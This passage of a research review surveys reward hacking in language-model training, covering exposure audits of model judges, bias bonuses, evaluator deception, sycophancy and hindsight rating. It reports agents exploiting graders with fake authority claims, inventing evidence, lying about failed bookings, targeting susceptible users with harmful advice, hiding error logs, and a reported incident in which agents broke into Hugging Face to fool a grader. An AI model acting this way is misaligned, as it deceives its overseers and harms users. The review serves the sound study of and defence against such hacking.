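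Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. The correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, far lower than studies reported in 2023. But the judges compared ordinary pairs of answers, in which the effect of length is hard to separate from that of content, and training can produce answers much longer than any in those pairs.

Position bias also shows that a strong bias may be useless to an agent. The agent writes the answer but doesn't choose where it appears, so if the developer randomises the order, the bias gives training no behaviour to reinforce. An agent can exploit a bias only if something it does can trigger that bias, so the other half of the audit is measuring how often the agent already does it.

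### Exposure and the order of discovery

A flawed pattern's exposure is the rate at which the agent produces it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. Suppose an agent gives 256 responses at each training step. If it produces one flawed pattern 1% of the time and the judge accepts that pattern 90% of the time, the pattern earns 256 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 2.3 rewards per step. A second pattern, produced 2% of the time and accepted 60% of the time, earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1. Training should therefore find the second pattern first, even though an audit of the judge alone would rank the first as the greater danger.

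Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this prediction in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems with GRPO. A model judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the agent, recorded which answers were actually correct. They studied 14 kinds of pattern known to fool judges, including empty symbols, random characters, text posing as instructions to the grader, and bare claims that the answer is correct. They measured each judge's false-positive rate by submitting every pattern as the answer to 471 problems.

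The agent produced these patterns unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given fewer than 0.03 undeserved rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the agent's fine-tuning examples. They rotated these rates across three versions of the agent so that every pattern appeared at every rate. This let them change how often the agent produced a pattern without changing the judge.

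They then ran 36 main training runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges. For each pattern, they measured the share of test answers that showed the pattern, were wrong and still won the judge's approval. They counted the pattern as exploited when this share rose by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations. The agent exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the highest frequency in only 2. In 5 of the runs, that pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

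The false-positive rate alone still helps predict which flaws training will exploit. In the runs with the four main judges, exposure ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate. Exposure is much better at predicting which flaw training will exploit first.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the agent would exploit it. A fine-tuned judge scored 97.9% on ordinary answers, and the original model scored 93.3%. Yet on hard problems, the agent exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one of three. The fine-tuned judge accepted empty symbols on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. Ordinary test answers contain almost no empty symbols, so this flaw barely affected its accuracy score.

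The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, far more than is normal. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. In one run, which closely resembled the example above, the agent made unsupported claims of authority 2.1% of the time and the judge accepted 61% of them, for an exposure of 3.3. The agent claimed to be correct without showing any working 0.6% of the time and the judge accepted 90% of those claims, for an exposure of 1.4. The agent exploited the claims of authority first, at step 60. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the agent would exploit first in all six runs, including two in which it was the rarer pattern because the judge accepted it three times as often. The team had recorded all these predictions before training.

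Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation begins. In the main runs, the step t at which it began was close to

ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln(exposure),

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. For the two patterns in the first example, the formula gives step 89 for the commoner one and step 119 for the rarer one. The six extra runs went faster than this, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

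No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs, but 1.92 is not a safe limit, because the runs lasted only 300 steps. If the formula holds for longer runs, a pattern with an exposure of 0.5 would take off around step 575. Longer runs therefore require larger samples of the agent's behaviour. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 responses for each combination of starting agent and problem set. If a pattern never appears in a sample of that size, its exposure is almost certainly below 0.19. That was low enough for their runs but might not be for a run of several thousand steps.

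### Why exploitation happened only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues trained the agent on a hard set of problems, of which it initially solved about 17%, and an easy set, of which it initially solved about 76%. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the agent exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The judges accepted 14.7% of the flawed patterns on both sets, but each accepted answer was worth more on the hard set.

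In these runs GRPO compared eight answers to each prompt. An answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation, is its group-normalised advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces the answer. If the judge gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer's advantage is 2.47. If it accepts six, each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.54. Training therefore reinforces an exploit more strongly on hard prompts, where it is often the only accepted answer in its group, than on easy prompts, where the judge also accepts several correct answers.

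Answers where the exploit fails also affect training. If the judge accepts a pattern at rate a and all the agent's answers at rate q, the pattern's average advantage is proportional to (a − q) / √(q(1 − q)). When a is below q, the pattern does worse than the agent's average answer, and training suppresses it. Multiplying the average advantage by the pattern's frequency gives its net push. The table shows the net push for the two patterns from the example, assuming the judge accepts 21% of all answers on hard prompts and 64% on easy ones, which is typical of the vulnerable judges.

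| Pattern | Frequency | Acceptance | Rewards per step | Net push, hard prompts | Net push, easy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer | 1% | 90% | 2.3 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Commoner | 2% | 60% | 3.1 | 0.019 | −0.002 |

On hard prompts, training would still favour the more common pattern, but by less than its exposure suggests. On easy prompts, training would suppress that pattern and slowly favour the rarer one. This measure separated exploited from unexploited patterns in 99.3% of comparisons, slightly better than exposure did, and it requires only one more number, the judge's acceptance rate on the agent's ordinary answers. A developer should measure all three rates on the prompts the training run will use.

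The hard and easy sets also drew on different mixtures of sources, and the team did not train on sets from a single source, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of difficulty. Difficulty is still the most likely explanation, because the gap in advantage persisted among problems from one source.

### What happens after the first exploit

Exposure describes the agent at the start of training, so it predicts the first exploit but not later ones. In four of the two-pattern runs, the pattern that won first had the lower false-positive rate, and in three of these the other pattern later replaced it. This happened because, once the first exploit fills most of the comparison group, the average acceptance rate approaches that exploit's own rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can gain. In the example, the average would rise towards 60%, and the rarer pattern,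 with 90% acceptance, could then spread if the agent still produced it. In the fourth run, the agent had stopped producing the other pattern, and the first exploit remained.

Fixing one flaw may therefore delay exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the agent's first exploit was the same as before. In the other two, it blocked the pattern the agent had originally exploited first, and the agent exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than it had the original. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of the four runs. In the fourth, it predicted a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time, barely above its overall acceptance rate of 26%, so training hardly reinforced that pattern.

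These results come from one small agent and a list of patterns already known to researchers. Some judges rarely accept any of these patterns. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2026, which the team audited but did not use for training, accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems. The method will probably remain useful longer than the list, but it can rank only the patterns that someone has thought to include.

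### Biases that accompany good answers

The planted patterns replaced the answer entirely, whereas many biases concern a feature of an otherwise real answer, such as its tone. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied these with an environment called CHERRL. They used two model judges. One graded each answer against a list of criteria, and the other looked for a chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present:

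score = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not).

The researchers had added the bias themselves, so they could track it separately from the rest of the score. The clean score also came from a model judge, so it only approximates true quality.

The experiments covered four features (particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout) on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The agent, a model with 4 billion parameters, exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. The team counted exploitation as starting at the step when both the average bonus and the feature's share of high-scoring answers had passed set thresholds.

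Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, although every bonus was the same size. To explain the difference, the team calculated the odds ratio between each feature and task success over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. For example, if 20% of successful answers and 30% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, and their ratio is 0.58. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in unsuccessful ones.

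| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

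Within each task, exploitation began later when the odds ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often accompanies good answers, training reinforces it along with them, whereas the reward for a feature that accompanies bad answers has to outweigh their low scores. With six runs, this effect is hard to separate from that of how common each feature was at the start. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity explains the two settings without exploitation, blessing phrases in the instruction task and the fixed layout in the health task, which would fit the results on exposure.

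A late onset did not mean less harm. On a health benchmark, the agent scored 42.8 before training. Its result rose to 47.4 after training on the clean score alone, but fell to 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Once a feature began to spread, its speed depended on how easily the agent could produce it. When asked directly, the agent managed the fixed layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, however large the bonus, while the other exploited features spread much faster.

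Biases towards features of good work, such as citations or a clear structure, are likely to be among the first that training exploits. An increase in these features is also easy to mistake for improvement, so an audit should record which features accompany good answers as well as how often each appears.

### Judge quality and the gap between judge and agent

Developers also need to know how far and how fast an agent will exploit a given judge. One hypothesis is that this depends on the gap in ability between the judge and the agent, so a judge that is safe for a weak agent becomes unsafe for a strong one. Another is that it depends mainly on how well the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared these hypotheses by training two small agents, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges of different sizes and families.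 It tested 12 agent-judge pairings, which did not cover every combination.

The task was grade-school maths, and the judges saw no reference answer. Most of the exploits were fluent solutions containing a mistake. In one, every step was right until the agent added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller agent's approval rate on test problems rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

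None of the 12 pairings raised average test accuracy by more than four percentage points. As a check, Wang rewarded the agents directly for correct answers. The larger agent then improved by 5.4 points, so the judges explain its weaker results in the pairings. The smaller agent showed no clear gain even then, so its flat accuracy is not evidence against the judges.

Judge quality was the better predictor of the depth of exploitation. Wang measured quality by how often a judge scored a correct answer above a wrong one. Depth was the share of wrong answers that the judge came to accept, excluding the share covered by its initial error rate. Better judges tended to be fooled less deeply (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge was also fooled less deeply, but size did not predict depth across families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters,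 depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

Two planned comparisons of how quickly agents fooled their judges went against the gap account. In one, the smaller agent with a 3-billion-parameter judge had a wider gap than the larger agent with a 7-billion-parameter judge, so under that account it should have taken at least as long to fool its judge. Instead, it reached the halfway mark at about step 26, compared with step 90 for the larger agent.

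With only 12 pairings, Wang could not statistically separate judge quality from the gap as an explanation for either depth or pace. Wang also chose a new predictor of exploitation from the early results and tested it blind on three more judges. It did no better than the simple quality measure, but three judges were too few to settle the matter. The only judge smaller than its agent showed no effect of the gap, but it solved the problems about as well as the agent did and came from a different model family. The experiment therefore leaves open whether exploitation becomes much worse once an agent is clearly more capable than its judge, and it offers little reassurance to anyone using a weak judge to train a strong agent.

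Wang found that better judges resist exploitation, while Lyu and colleagues found that the more accurate judge was exploited more. The results probably differ because the exploits did. Wang's agents produced plausible wrong solutions, which ordinary accuracy tests include, whereas Lyu's agent produced strings that such tests leave out. A judge's accuracy is a useful predictor of its resistance only if the test includes the kinds of mistakes the agent will make during training.

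### Selection on quality and bias together

Evolutionary theory has an equation that connects these results. George Price published it in 1970, and Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a few lines. Suppose a population contains several types, each with a fitness f and some trait z. Selection multiplies each type's share by its fitness divided by the average fitness. The average trait then changes from one generation to the next by

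change in average z = Cov(f, z) / average f + transmission,

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when fitter types have more of the trait. Transmission is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring.

For a training run, let fitness be the reward, and let z be 1 if an answer has some feature and 0 if it doesn't. If a share p of answers has the feature, the covariance is

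p(1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it).

In CHERRL, responses with a feature differ in reward from those without it by the bonus plus the difference in clean score. A feature therefore spreads if the bonus is larger than any drop in clean score that comes with it. It spreads slowly if its frequency, p, is low, because p(1 − p) is then small. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature usually comes with a higher clean score, which adds to the bonus. In Lyu's experiments the judge only accepts or rejects, and the same expression becomes p(a − q), where a is the pattern's acceptance rate and q is the average acceptance rate. This is also the main part of the net push in the table above. The audit therefore estimates the first term of Price's equation before training.

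The equation always holds because it is a way of accounting for change, but it makes predictions only when combined with an assumption about transmission. In training, the transmission term includes each update's side effects on the agent's other answers, which nobody can yet calculate in advance.

Harris uses a related model to study the long run, when AI systems design their successors and people decide which ones get computing power. Suppose a system's fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and a contribution from deceiving its evaluators. Harris proves that, under certain conditions, selection pushes this sum to its maximum, which requires both contributions to reach the highest levels the population can achieve. Greater capability doesn't replace deception, because deception adds to fitness however capable the system is.

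The proof assumes that fitness has an upper limit, that the two qualities pass to successors independently, and that every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy of itself that will only ever make further copies. The independence assumption is the most doubtful for ordinary training. Self-praise takes space from content in an answer of limited length, and in CHERRL the agent that learned to praise itself became worse at the task. When the two qualities compete, selection favours the combination with the highest total, which may include less capability than the agent started with. The model also leaves out systems that respond strategically to their evaluators.

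Harris provisionally advises basing selection on objective criteria rather than human judgement. This would remove the pressure to deceive people, but it would not prevent reward hacking. Such criteria exist only for some tasks, and a developer who adopts them still has to audit the checker.

### Agents that reason about their grader

The audit assumes that an agent's patterns are habits that appear at a rate the developer can measure. But an agent that reasons about its grader can work out what will earn approval and produce it deliberately. Psychologists have long had a similar problem with human subjects. They call the cues that let participants guess what a study is about, and behave as they think the researchers expect, "demand characteristics."

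The same thing could happen in training even if the agent has no hidden goal. Language models are trained on text about human feedback, reward models and safety tests before their reinforcement learning begins, so a model may sometimes recognise what a prompt is testing and adjust its answer accordingly. If those answers score higher, training reinforces the habit of guessing what the grader will reward. Apollo Research and OpenAI observed a change of this kind in an experimental model trained only to improve its capabilities. The share of test runs in which it reasoned openly about being evaluated rose from 2% early in training to 20.6% late in training.

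A model that was scheming, or hiding its real goals, might write similar reasoning. If the model has only learned to guess what the grader wants, it should do so less when nothing in the prompt suggests a test, whereas a hidden goal should persist. The experimental model was tested only in settings that resembled evaluations, so those tests can't show which explanation is right. In the meantime, a developer can add this reasoning to the patterns in the audit, count how often the agent writes it, and check whether the answers that follow it score higher than others.

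In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and concluded that the agents' main motive was apparently to learn how to fool their grader. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they found a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days on getting the grader to accept it. Sampling such agents beforehand would not have given a useful estimate of the exploit's frequency, because they developed it during the task. For agents this capable, the ranking by exposure covers only the habits they start with, so a developer also has to restrict what the agents can find out about the grader and whether they can reach it.

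## What happens when human approval is the reward

The exploits in the last section mostly fooled model judges. A careful person wouldn't accept an empty symbol as the answer to a maths problem, but people have other biases, including some they don't know about. Some examples come from vision.

### Small image changes that alter what people see

Slight changes to an image's pixels can make a neural network misclassify it even when people see no difference. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) looked for small changes that would affect people too. For each photograph of an animal, they used a neural network to find the small change that would most alter the network's own answer. They showed each altered photograph for 200 milliseconds to people recruited online, who chose among nine kinds of animal.

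Changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. The team then used networks that had learned to resist the smallest changes by training on altered images. Changes designed with one of these networks stopped people from reporting the original animal about 90% of the time. When the team designed changes to make people see a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Random changes of the same size have no such effect. In follow-up tests, varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people stopped reporting the original animal.

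Much smaller changes can also sway people, but only slightly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of one photograph for as long as they liked and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though neither showed one. With the smallest changes, at most 2 steps on a 256-step brightness scale, people picked the predicted image 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A neural network picked it 85.3% of the time. People also made few mistakes when naming what was in a single altered image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks on such images fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled which images and answer options people saw.

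These studies bear on training only indirectly, because the researchers searched for the changes by computer and no agent learned from anyone's approval. The studies still show that people can have strong biases that random testing would miss, and that someone with a good enough model of human perception can find them. The failure of the ordinary network's changes suggests that many exploits learned against a reward model won't work on people. It also suggests that a reward model closer to human judgement might lead an agent to exploits that do work on people, though the researchers didn't test this.

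### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for this kind of transfer with text in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, typically around 3,800 words long, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

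For the reading task, the team trained one agent on a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments, and another on a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the team rewarded the agent for passing the benchmark's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

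Real people then judged the agents' answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programming evaluators were 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

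| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The agents' accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval came from exploiting the evaluators. On questions the agent got wrong both before and after training, the false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading setting and by 18.3 in programming. After training, evaluators in the first reading setting did worse than chance.

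Carelessness does not explain the results. Programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained agent's programs (558 seconds, versus 540), and the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting.

The trained reading agents invented more plausible evidence and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the original agent sometimes switched to the other partway through. The trained programming agent wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the code often passed. One of its programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but all of the evaluator's. The original agent's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its layout was clear enough for the evaluator to spot the mistake.

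Wen and colleagues also trained agents directly on whether their answers were correct. These agents became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. Finally, the team tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar detector had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but theirs did little better than chance on programs from the agent trained on human approval. A detector's success at catching planted flaws is therefore weak evidence that it will catch flaws that arise in training.

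### The reward model never saw the story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reported serious faults in the training code. In the reading task, the reward model was given the question, both answers and the agent's argument, but not the story, so it had no way to determine which answer was right. The agent seldom saw enough of the story either, because the code cut each story to less than a tenth of the average story's length. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened versions did not contain enough to settle the answer. An agent trained this way can still learn to sound right, even though it can do little to increase its reward by being right. When the team re-ran the original code, the agent gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

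They then repaired one setting, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the agent and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the agent reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on access to the full story. But accuracy still didn't fall as the reward rose, which suggests that the original decline also depended on the older model or the way the team had prompted it.

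Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and only human evaluators could show whether an agent that is right 72% of the time had become more convincing when it was wrong. They also did not re-run the reading setting that produced the 24.1-point rise, although its reward model lacked the story too. In the programming task, they found that the code had truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

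According to the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as part of a realistic test of human evaluation. This defense has some merit, since most people would need about 15 minutes to read a story that the evaluators had three minutes to check. But the original paper did not mention the cuts and presented its training as standard practice. A developer who could give the reward model the whole story would have good reason to do so.

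The faults in the training code don't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after training. The results still suggest that when agents had little chance of finding the right answer, training them to convince a stand-in for people also made them more convincing to real people. This matters outside faulty experiments because developers often train agents on problems that the agents can't yet solve. But the results no longer show that ordinary training has this effect when the agent can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it.

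The programming result is the more persuasive of the two because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward resembled how evaluators checked programs. The comparison with the agents trained on correctness also supports it. If those agents had the same shortened inputs, the shortening alone can't explain why the other agents became so misleading.

### Why users are easier to target than paid annotators

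Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising approval gives an agent an incentive to mislead, but they distinguish paid annotators from users. An agent usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, whereas a user may reveal their opinions, worries and plans in the conversation. Users also tend to rate an answer before seeing its consequences, and they may want support for a decision they have already made. Developers are still drawn to users' ratings because they are free and plentiful.

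In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what such training could produce. (Micah Carroll is also an author of the critique.) The researchers used language models to simulate users, who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in conversations about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. The agent began as a safety-trained version of Llama 3. Within a few rounds of training on these ratings, it was encouraging users to take drugs or steal, and agreeing with extreme political views. In the booking task, where every booking failed and users couldn't see the error, it learned to say that the booking had gone through.

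The simulated users in these runs all rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. So for the conversations about personal problems, the team made only some users easy to influence and had the rest reward sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the agent learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while advising everyone else properly. It still did this when the descriptions didn't explicitly call the susceptible users gullible.

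An example shows why average ratings hide this. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible, and that they approve of harmful advice 90% of the time and sound advice 30% of the time. Other users approve of harmful advice 10% of the time and sound advice 60% of the time. The three possible strategies then earn the following approval.

| Strategy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Harmful advice to everyone | 11.6% |
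| Sound advice to everyone | 59.4% |
| Harmful advice to susceptible users only | 60.6% |

An agent that can't tell users apart has no reason to give harmful advice. An agent that can tell them apart gains a little by targeting the susceptible 2% of users, which raises the overall approval rate by only 1.2 points. An auditor who averaged over all users would find that they accept harmful advice 11.6% of the time and would probably rank the risk as minor, so the developer has to measure acceptance separately for different kinds of user.

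Standard tests of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and toxicity also failed to reveal the problem, as the agent trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training. Mixing ordinary safety data into training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up three quarters of the data. The team also had a model judge remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the agent stopped lying about bookings and began deceiving users in another way, by subtly discouraging them from booking.

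Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they chose situations where they expected trouble. Their results show that a model can learn in training to identify and exploit a susceptible minority of users, if such users exist and their conversation reveals that they are susceptible. The results don't show how common such users are or how often they would reward harmful advice.

### Agreeable answers and the GPT-4o update

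Agreeing with people is a milder way to win their approval, and it isn't clear how much they favour it. In the matched pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, people chose the overly agreeable answer only about half the time. But they were comparing prepared answers as outsiders. Someone who has just described their own plan to a chatbot may be more pleased to hear that it is good.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release. OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with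 changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested they liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI went with the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

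One weakness of this process was that the trial wasn't an independent check. It measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the company had just added to the reward. If users reward agreement, an agent trained on their ratings will do well in such a trial even if its answers haven't improved. The expert testers gave more independent evidence, but their doubts were hard to quantify.

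This is first-hand evidence that exploitation of user approval can reach a widely used product. It is weaker evidence of the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

The simulated users in the booking task approved of a lie because they couldn't see that the booking had failed, much as the robot hand's evaluators couldn't judge depth through the camera. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the evaluator sees some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the agent by the value they expect it to have achieved. Training on this judgement favours the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator on average.

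In one of their examples, an agent installs software. It first installs a driver, worth 1 point, and can then try to install a second program. Success is worth 10 more points and failure costs 5. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can set the installation to hide error messages, so that a failure leaves no entry in the log, but the evaluator would object and count a hidden failure as 1 point worse than a visible one. The total is therefore 11 after a success, −4 after a visible failure and −5 after a hidden one.

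Now suppose the second installation works half the time. If the log doesn't mention it, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure (−5) or stopped after the driver (1). The evaluator therefore values such a log at −2, which is better than a visible failure.

| What the agent does | True value | How it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the installation and logs errors | ½(11) + ½(−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
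| Tries the installation and hides errors | ½(11) + ½(−5) = 3.0 | ½(11) + ½(−2) = 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks better to the evaluator, so training on approval favours hiding them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. An agent shows it if it leads the evaluator to overestimate its results more than the best agent would, and also looks better overall than that agent. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything or to know what the evaluator believes.

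A more suspicious evaluator can prevent this. If the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at s, a log with no entry looks worth 1 − 6s. This falls below −4, the value of a visible failure, once s is greater than 5/6. The evaluator's suspicion of ½ might have been accurate before training. But once the agent has learned to hide every failure, each log without an entry conceals one, and the right value of s is 1. If the evaluator noticed the change, hiding a failure would lower the agent's reward. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between appearance and truth disappears for an evaluator who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves, though they regard this as unrealistic.

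A suspicious evaluator can also reward the wrong choice. Suppose that the installation works only 10% of the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 0.9. The agent should stop after the driver and collect its 1 point, but to the evaluator this looks worth 1 − 5.4 = −4.4. Trying the installation and logging the likely failure is worth, and looks worth, 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5. Hiding errors looks worth about −2.9. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the logged failure proves that the agent hid nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which an agent does worse work to correct an evaluator's low opinion of it.

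In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan interviews Emmons, who co-wrote the paper and illustrates both problems with a child told to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the furniture is deceptive inflation. It is overjustification if the child carries a broom through the living room just so that his parents look up from the television and see him working. Filan compares overjustification with costly signalling, in which a signaller proves something about itself by bearing a cost. But Emmons points out that here the parents bear the cost, while the child gains their approval.

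The paper's main theorem applies when the same events always produce the same observations. If an agent is the best possible by the evaluator's judgement but not by true value, and the truly best agent doesn't look best to the evaluator, then the first agent must show at least one of these two problems, deceptive inflation or overjustification. The theorem concerns the best-looking agent, which real training may never reach, and it assumes that people choose more consistently than they do.

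Lang and colleagues also tested a way to correct for the evaluator's limited view. If the developer knows what the evaluator believes on seeing each log, the developer can account for those beliefs when training the reward model on the evaluator's choices. This correction produced the right behaviour in three of four small simulated cases where ordinary training chose the wrong one. It failed in the first installation example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had set it to hide errors. The developer therefore can't infer separate values for those two outcomes from the evaluator's choices, and a reward model that fits the choices perfectly may still reward hiding errors.

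## Helping people judge what they cannot easily check

The evaluator in the installation example judged the agent from a log, before anyone had tried to use the software. An evaluator who rated it a day later would have seen the hidden failure. Developers who rely on human raters can delay the rating. They can also help the rater with a model that criticises the answer, two models that argue about it, or an agent trained to write answers that are easy to check.

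### Rating an answer after seeing its consequences

Waiting for real consequences is slow and can hurt people, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them. A user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, such as which television to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome without relying on what the chatbot said, and the rater scores the conversation only after seeing that outcome. The chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, because the rater sees whether the television has the feature the user wanted.

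Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as shop assistants, while a larger Llama model played the user and simulated the outcomes. True utility was 0 if the user bought nothing, −1 if the purchase lacked a required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. When the simulated user rated each conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training but utility fell below zero. One chatbot said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the user needed, though neither did. When the simulated user gave its ratings in hindsight, after seeing the simulated outcome, satisfaction and utility both rose.

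Two hundred people then tried the finished chatbots.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

One chatbot was far more useful than the other, but their immediate ratings hardly differed. This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, though a model supplied all the training feedback and people tested only the results.

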